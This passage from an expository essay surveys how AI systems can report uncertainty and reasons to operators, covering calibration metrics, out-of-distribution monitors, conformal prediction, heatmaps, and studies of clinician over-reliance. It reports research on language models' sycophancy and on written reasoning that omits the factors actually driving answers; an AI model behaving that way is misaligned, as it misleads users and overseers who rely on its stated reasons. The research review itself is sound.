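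Nobody can check this for every value of p with a finite number of outputs. Researchers therefore sort the outputs into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

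Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95%, but only 51 of them (85%) are right. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70%, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Most confidence scores come from the last step of a neural network's calculation. The network computes a raw number for each possible class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

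pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities serves as the confidence score. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is about 94%.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were much more accurate than older ones but overconfident. One reason is that a network can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence after it has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number, which developers choose using data they held back from training. Dividing the three logits by 2 lowers the confidence from 94% to 74% and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Overconfidence is also less general than it first appeared. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer designs, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

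A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless to an operator. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a system can achieve an ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every output. If a system is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell a right output from a wrong one. In Lee and See's terms for trust, the score has calibration but no resolution.

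The ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, so many prefer the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. The system that always reports 80% scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a system that reported 100% for every right output and 0% for every wrong one would score 0.

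Users of a commercial language model often can't see its internal probabilities, but they can ask it to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models scored above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing at random among four answers and always reporting 25% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

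Wang and colleagues found that three small open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. Further training that rewarded one model for good calibration reduced its expected calibration error, but its confidence did not get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Such models may still contain information about how likely they are to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

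### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Even a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead operators on unfamiliar inputs, when they most need help. Developers calibrate the score on data like the training data, and Sinha and colleagues observe that it is hard to keep a score calibrated once the inputs change. Softmax also has to divide 100% among the classes the network was trained on, so a network trained only to recognise cats and dogs will divide its probability between those two even when given a picture of an aeroplane.

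Researchers have therefore developed separate scores for how unfamiliar an input is. The oldest of the common ones reuses the softmax confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. An operator who saw only that figure would have no reason to be suspicious. But the network gave a real digit higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the confidence is misleading as a probability but useful for ranking inputs, with the lowest values the most suspect.

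Softmax discards some information that could improve this ranking. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%, and so do logits of 14, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Yet high logits tend to mean that the network has found strong evidence of something it knows. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps the overall level:

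E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

This is called the energy of the input x. It is about −4.1 for the first set of logits and −14.1 for the second. Ordinary training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In one example, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.0 for a photograph of the usual kind and 0.99 for an image of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

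Another method looks at an earlier stage of the calculation. Before a network computes its logits, it converts the input into features, an embedding like the ones that onboarding software uses to group similar cases. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new input lies from the training examples in this space. For each class c they calculate the average feature vector μ꜀, and for all classes together the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

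D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

where f(x) is the feature vector of the new input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more where the training examples hardly vary. As an illustration, take body temperature and pulse as the only two features, with standard deviations of 0.5 °C and 12 beats per minute, and suppose that they vary independently. A temperature 2 °C above the class average is four standard deviations away and adds 16 to the distance. A pulse two beats above average adds only 0.03. If the features are correlated, the formula also picks up unusual combinations of values that would each be normal on their own.

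None of these scores directly measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the scores measure only whether the network is unsure which known class to choose or whether its features look unusual. Training a network to tell cars from trucks, for example, doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish a dog from both.

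### Disagreement and prediction sets

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a method in which every network has the same design and sees all the training data. The networks differ only because each starts from different random settings and sees the examples in a different order. Five networks are the recommended default, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities.

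All five networks should give similar answers where training data are plentiful. For inputs far from the data, their answers depend more on each network's random starting weights, so disagreement is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A common measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities, which *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses to sort real astronomical detections from false ones.

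Suppose all five networks give a patient a 50% risk of deteriorating. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is zero, which suggests a patient of a known kind whose future is hard to predict. If the five networks instead give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 28 percentage points. A nurse who saw only the average could not tell these two patients apart. For outputs that are quantities, such as a blood pressure, each network predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble's variance is

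σ² = average of σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The first term is the uncertainty that the networks predict, and the second is how much their predictions differ. The method requires training and running several networks instead of one.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one. At an Army workshop summarised in National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth explained the steps, which work with any existing model:

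1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when the label y fits badly with the model's prediction for the input x. One option is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each example in a set that the developers held back from training.
3. Find the threshold q below which 95% of these scores fall.
4. For a new input, report every label whose score is no higher than q.

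Suppose q is 0.9, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 10%. For a grainy picture of a small animal, a model might give 50% to squirrel, 30% to weasel, 15% to muskrat and 5% to truck. The operator would see "squirrel, weasel or muskrat". The set shows which labels the model is uncertain between, and its size indicates how uncertain the model is.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the right label 95% of the time, on average over all cases. If 400 of 10,000 patients belong to a small minority, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 9,500 of the other 9,600 patients and for none of the 400, and the overall rate would still be 95%. Roth warned that this could happen to any group that makes up less than 5% of the population. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but people belong to several groups at once, for instance by age,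 sex and illness. Roth presented a newer algorithm that aims for 95% in each of many overlapping groups.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples held back. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces different images, the old threshold may be too low, and the sets may omit the right answer much more than 5% of the time. According to Roth, the newer algorithm can tolerate such shifts. But its coverage approaches the target only over a long series of cases, so the sets may still omit the right answer too often for the first patients on the new scanner.

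### Turning a score into an alarm

A busy operator can't interpret an energy of −7.11, so designers usually build the score into a runtime monitor. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) defines a robot's runtime monitor as a system that raises an alarm when it detects anomalies or potential hazards. The rule can be as simple as raising an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The alarm may go to the operator, or it may trigger a fallback such as landing, as it does for the drone in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023).

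Developers rarely have a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet, so they usually set the threshold τ using ordinary inputs. They score many of these and choose τ so that, for example, only 5% score above it. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, provided that ordinary inputs stay the same, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches still depends on which ones the system meets.

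Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. Most are false because ordinary inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1, the same base-rate problem that affects eCART's alerts.

Such an alarm still raises the probability that an input is unfamiliar from 1% to 16%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.05%, since only five of the 9,410 unflagged inputs are unfamiliar. But an operator who expects every alarm to be real will be wrong about five times out of six.

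A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. The second and third rows below show its possible results for the same 10,000 inputs.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar inputs caught (of 100) | Ordinary inputs flagged (of 9,900) | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| Medium | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
| Strict | 50 | 10 | 60 | 83% |

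Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one catches 30 more unfamiliar inputs but adds 89 false alarms, or about three for each. Moving from medium to loose catches only 15 more and adds 396 false alarms, or about 26 for each. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an alarm, the false alarms from this last step add 33 hours of work. That may be worthwhile if a missed case is likely to kill someone, but not if the usual result is a slightly worse estimate. The best threshold depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a miss does, and the developer of the detector may not know either.

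The harm a miss can do also varies from moment to moment. Sinha and colleagues note that a delivery drone can safely overlook an unfamiliar species of bird in the distance but could crash if it overlooks a nearby tree. They want monitors to consider how an error would affect the whole system. Such a monitor could raise an alarm on weaker evidence for objects in the flight path than for distant ones.

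The share of alarms that are real depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Nobody knows this exactly, and it can change suddenly. With the loose threshold, if only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, about 2% of the alarms would be real. If a new scanner made half of all inputs unfamiliar, the monitor would raise about 5,000 alarms, and 95% of them would be real. An operator who sees alarms jump from 6% to 50% of inputs should suspect that something has changed, even if most earlier alarms were false.

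It is also generous to assume that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. When Liu and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images, the energy score missed an average of 33% of the unfamiliar ones across six test sets, and the softmax confidence missed 51%. With the energy score's figures, the example would yield 562 alarms, 12% of them for unfamiliar inputs. The system may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case checking even a true alarm prevents no error.

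### What self-reporting offers against each kind of trouble

Self-reporting is most promising for unfamiliar inputs, such as the patient with a transplanted heart. If the patient's fast resting pulse is unusual in combination with their other values, a distance score could flag the case even if nobody had considered transplant patients beforehand. Self-reporting also handles updates better than teaching operators the system's limits, because developers can recalculate the scores and thresholds for each new version without retraining operators.

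Bad data should trigger an alarm when it looks strange. A heart rate of 8 is far from anything in the records of living patients, but a reading of 90 that should have been 80 looks normal, so no score based on the input alone could single it out. When the change is gradual, such as dirt building up on a lens, no single image may stand out, but a monitor that tracks the average score over weeks could detect the drift.

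Self-reporting of malfunctions is most promising in robots, because a robot can predict what it should observe next. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method that continually compares a robot's observations with its predictions and reassesses its chances of success when the two diverge. This might reveal a worn motor. But if a broken connection leaves yesterday's score on a nurse's screen, the system has no new input to assess, and a simple check on the age of the data would be more useful than any of the scores above.

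Some researchers hope the same detectors will catch attacks. Lee and colleagues proposed their distance score for adversarial inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, reasoning that a model may confidently label an altered image even though its features are unlike those of any real class. The National Academies committee was more cautious about backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it as a trigger. Testers cannot try every possible trigger. The committee recommended monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance and suggested testing those monitors with simulated attacks.

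Extraneous factors are the hardest case. DARPA wanted systems to report the factors that may influence their actions, but a measure of unfamiliarity does not identify them. If a hospital's marker appeared on thousands of training X-rays, a new X-ray with the same marker is familiar. The confidence may be high, the distance small and the ensemble in agreement, because all five networks learned from the same X-rays. An alarm becomes likely only when the usual association breaks. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that has learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchen around them and then finds one on a sofa. As long as the pans stay in the kitchen, the robot labels them correctly, and the operator cannot tell from its scores that it relies on the kitchen.

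## Showing operators the reasons behind an output

An operator cannot tell from a confidence score that a model is right for the wrong reason, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A radiologist who could see that the model had based its diagnosis on the marker would know not to rely on that diagnosis, even without knowing anything about the training data. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

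### Right for the wrong reason

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams announced models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had typically taken X-rays of infected people from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to find out what they had learned. Their version of such a dataset had 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

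The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that affect the output most, often highlighted the side markers, arrows and image edges. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and an uninfected patient's image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the first image and rose for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds significantly less. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because the two collections positioned patients differently.

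Testing a model at a new hospital does not expose every such shortcut. Patients' positions also predicted the diagnosis in a second dataset, from Spain, so a model that relied on position could still score well there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore consider explanations a prerequisite for clinical use.

Some extraneous factors are much harder to see than a marker. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for this, and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

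With a language model, the extraneous factor is often the user. Models shift their stated positions towards whatever the user appears to believe, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) notes that it persists in models of different sizes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. If two friends quarrel and each asks a model who was wrong, the answer may depend on which friend is asking.

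### What each kind of explanation shows

The simplest heatmaps show, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly:

Rᵢ = |∂f(x) ÷ ∂xᵢ|

where f(x) is the model's output for the image x and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The result is often speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found that clinicians had evaluated another method, Grad-CAM, more often than any other. It works deeper inside the network, at the last layer that still keeps track of position. Each of that layer's filters produces a coarse grid Aₖ, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by αₖ, the average effect of its values on the output, and adds the grids together:

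L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Software then stretches the heatmap L over the image. The operator can see which areas influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. A bright patch over a rib could mean that the model responded to a fracture, low bone density or unusual contrast.

For a model that works from a table of values, such as an early-warning score, the usual explanation lists how much each value contributed. A common method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Software compares the output with and without feature i for every combination S of the other features and takes a weighted average:

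φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when every feature outside S is set to a typical value.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10% with typical values, 20% with the patient's actual pulse, 25% with the actual oxygen level and 50% with both. Pulse adds 10 points on its own and 25 when the actual oxygen level is already included, so its contribution is the average, 17.5 points. Oxygen's contribution, calculated the same way, is 22.5 points, and the two add up to the full rise of 40. A nurse who sees only these two figures cannot tell that 15 of the 40 points arise because both values are abnormal at once. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates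 the effects of pairs as well. The number of combinations doubles with each feature and passes a million at 20 features, so in practice software uses a sample of them.

An explanation can also consist of training examples. Software can retrieve the past cases most similar to the new one, or estimate which training examples would change the output most if they were removed from the training data. A method called TCAV tests a concept that the user supplies. To test whether stripes matter, for example, the user collects images with and without stripes, and the software calculates how strongly the difference between the network's representations of the two sets affects the output. Counterfactual explanations show a small change to the input that would reverse the output.

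Language models can link to sources and write out their reasoning. To provide the links, software usually searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt and instructs the model to cite them. The reader can open a passage and check whether it supports the claim, but a citation does not prove that the model based its answer on that passage. The model writes its reasoning before the answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may leave out parts of the prompt that also affected the answer.

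### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a problem with the COVID-19 models when they made their heatmaps, but an operator usually has no such suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to someone who did not know what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

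The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared on images of children before puberty. To check whether a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the cue, and sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

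When an image carried the tag, heatmaps from the defective models usually highlighted it. The researchers scored each heatmap's visual similarity to an ideal one that showed only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Heatmaps from the sound models, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, and DeGrave and colleagues needed the swap to support their claim. For images without the tag, the heatmaps did not show that anything was wrong. Blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

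Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no forewarning | Defective model, no forewarning | Sound model, forewarned | Defective model, forewarned |
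|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without forewarning, no group conclusively rejected the defective model. The explanations made people warier of it, and the median fell from 4 to 3, but the influential examples made people just as wary of the sound model. Only people who had both the forewarning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. TCAV, the method that produces those scores, works only if someone has thought to test the right concept.

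*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different explanations detect unknown cues and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains enough information to identify a defective model, an operator may not be able to see it.

### Catching errors with the reasons in view

One could object to these tests that heatmaps describe a complicated model only roughly, and that operators would do better with an exact account. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people an exact account, using a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of apartments with the help of a formula. Some saw the formula with all its numbers, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two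 features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

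The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the apartment's unusual layout essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

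These participants were laypeople recruited online. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI help, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model came with a heatmap.

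The researchers had also deliberately trained some biased models. According to the University of Michigan, one of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The effect of adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but not enough to offset the harm from the biased models. The heatmap did contain a clue, but a doctor had to work out from a highlighted bone that the model was in effect basing its output on the patient's age.

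Radiographers had similar difficulty in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). The 94 participants, more than half of them students, examined X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a heatmap and finally the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only six explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found an improvement, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong outputs. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Both studies that found an improvement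 used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement, in one case by presenting contrasting explanations.

The review's other results look much more favorable to explanations, which increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and improved decisions in 23 of 34. But greater trust is harmful when the output is wrong, and some of the improvement in decisions came from the AI rather than the explanation. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI and 88.5% with the AI and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Clinicians' opinions of explanations are also an unreliable guide to their effect. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness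 did not correlate with whether it changed the dose they prescribed.

A wrong explanation can do harm of its own. In a study by He and colleagues, eight doctors set insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with the recommendation and its reasons. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units, then 1.01, then 0.89. Adding the reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, but the doctors' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

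In another test with ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each contribution belonged to the wrong feature. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and the doctors did not know about the change. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or even reversed, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may come from doctors who rightly became less sure. Still, the content of the explanations evidently affected the doctors, so a bad explanation can make a useful recommendation less helpful.

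He and colleagues tried to prevent bad explanations by adding medical rules to the software that produced them. This raised the share of items that experts judged fully correct from 52.5% to 74.3%. However, the rules changed only the explanations, not the model that chose the doses. In one example, according to the original explanation, a recent cut in insulin followed by rising blood sugar had lowered the recommended dose, which is medically backwards. According to the explanation produced with the rules, the same combination had raised it. If the model did respond the wrong way, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from the doctor.

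### Explanations written by language models

A language model's written reasoning can omit the factor that decided its answer, even though it may seem easier to judge than a heatmap because it is in plain words. Raval and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues altered prompts in ways that affected models' answers. The models' reasoning sounded plausible but left out the alterations. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a contract clause is enforceable and adds that a colleague thinks so. If the remark changes the answer from no to yes, the reasoning may still cover only the case law. The lawyer could check every step without learning that the colleague's opinion had changed the answer.

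Developers also use language models to explain what other software is doing. Raval and colleagues built a program that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. They had three language models explain each of the program's actions in a sentence. For ten time steps they added 600 megawatts to the demand readings, as an attacker with access to a meter might. This shifted the program's estimate of demand by up to 490 megawatts. The language models wrote 30 explanations in that period, and none mentioned a problem. One described an increase in generation as routine, although the program had made it in response to a false reading.

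The researchers also selected cases in which the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction although it had a better option. The models justified the action in 80–95% of these cases, with 20 cases for each model.

These figures probably overstate how often such failures occur in general. The researchers asked the models to explain the program's action without the maths, and when the action was wrong, their prompt also implied that it was correct. The false readings shifted the estimate by only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers did not test whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught them. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, but even a newer model that receives only the corrupted readings can describe them accurately and still mislead the operator.

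Users have particular trouble noticing sycophancy because the output agrees with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether telling them about it helps. Participants talked to an AI about a personal conflict while a banner stayed on the screen. One version said only that they were talking to an AI, another disclosed that the AI was sycophantic, and a third also described the effects of sycophancy. The labels changed how participants saw the AI, but none made them meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship or less convinced that they were in the right. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI had affected both of these attitudes. Users who know about an extraneous factor may therefore still be unable to discount it, perhaps because they cannot tell what the advice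 would have been without it.

Some users experiment to find out what influenced an answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who became suspicious of stock praise such as "Fantastic" and compared its answers with books, search results or other models. Some asked again while pretending to be a different person. As with the marker swap in the X-ray study, they changed only the suspected factor and checked whether the answer changed. This test can reveal an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning, but the user has to suspect the influence first. These accounts also come only from users who noticed the flattery, so they don't show how many others missed it.

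### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Defenders of explanations reply that most of those tested so far take too much work to check. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) summarises an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of accepting the output. Suppose one output in 20 is wrong. An operator who checks every explanation spends 40 minutes for each error found if a check takes two minutes, but just over three minutes if it takes ten seconds. On this account, skipping a laborious check is a sensible use of time, and explanations that are easier to check should reduce over-reliance.

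Links to sources are the clearest example. If a model states that a contract allows 30 days' notice and links to the clause, a lawyer can check the clause in seconds without needing to know what led the model to its answer. A heatmap is less useful, because knowing where a model found its evidence doesn't settle whether a patient has pneumonia. The defenders' reply is convincing for outputs that someone can verify on the spot. It is much less convincing for a risk score, because a nurse can't look up whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow.

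Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, feature contributions and examples, with 26 people who thought aloud as they worked on one task with tables of data and one with text. Feature contributions increased over-reliance on the AI and did not improve decisions. Each example-based explanation showed two similar training cases with the AI's predictions and the right answers, so participants could see whether the AI had been right about comparable cases. These explanations reduced over-reliance, and people who had them did better than either people or the AI alone. They are closer to evidence about the AI's record than to an account of its reasons. Similar evidence, a figure for the AI's accuracy on similar individuals, helped participants in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues.

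The study was small. Its participants were mostly technical specialists, and having to think aloud may have made them more attentive than usual. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature contributions. Researchers have used different kinds of examples for different tasks, so the results are hard to compare.

An experiment that varied only the effort of checking could settle much of the dispute. Professionals would judge real outputs, some of them wrong because of an extraneous factor that nobody had mentioned. One group would see only the outputs, another would also see explanations that took minutes to check, and a third would see the same information in a form that took seconds. A fourth would see shuffled explanations, as in the insulin study, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one. If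 the defenders are right, over-reliance should fall as checking gets easier, without a matching rise in under-reliance. If over-reliance does not fall, effort was not the main obstacle. The experiment would need many participants, because even with 457 clinicians Jabbour and colleagues could not rule out either a seven-point benefit or no benefit.

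## Building safety that does not depend on the operator's judgement

Teaching, warnings and explanations all depend on the operator to notice the relevant information, understand it and act in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to do all three. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were under no such pressure, and some also had heatmaps, but biased models still lowered their accuracy. Some researchers and engineers conclude that safety should not depend on the operator in this way. They want employers to adopt procedures that catch lapses of judgement, and developers to build systems that stay within safe limits even if nobody notices a fault.

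### Doubts about calibration as a goal

Operators tend to pay less attention as a system improves. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that fails regularly keeps people checking. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and its operator catches 30, so 20 get through. A better version makes only 30 errors, but the operator seldom sees one, checks less carefully and catches only five, so 25 get through. If the better version made fewer than 20 errors, however, fewer would get through than before even if the operator caught none.

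Pfaff also argues that matching trust to reliability makes sense only where there is a right answer. If software labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, someone can in principle check. But if it recommends a plan of attack, nobody can know beforehand whether the plan is right, and the outcome may not show it either, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed. Benk and Sokol raised the same difficulty about the treatment a patient would want.

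Pfaff would therefore judge people, software, data and procedures together by how well they fit their environment. In every decision cycle, commanders and their staff would ask whether the arrangement presents relevant information intelligibly, whether it produces plausible explanations of what is going on, and whether results lead people to revise their understanding. They would also watch for drift. Erin Chiou and John Lee make a related case in *Trusting Automation* (2023). Although Lee co-wrote the 2004 paper that set out calibration, resolution and specificity, he and Chiou want designers to look beyond the match between trust and reliability to how well people and automation respond to each other as goals and circumstances change.

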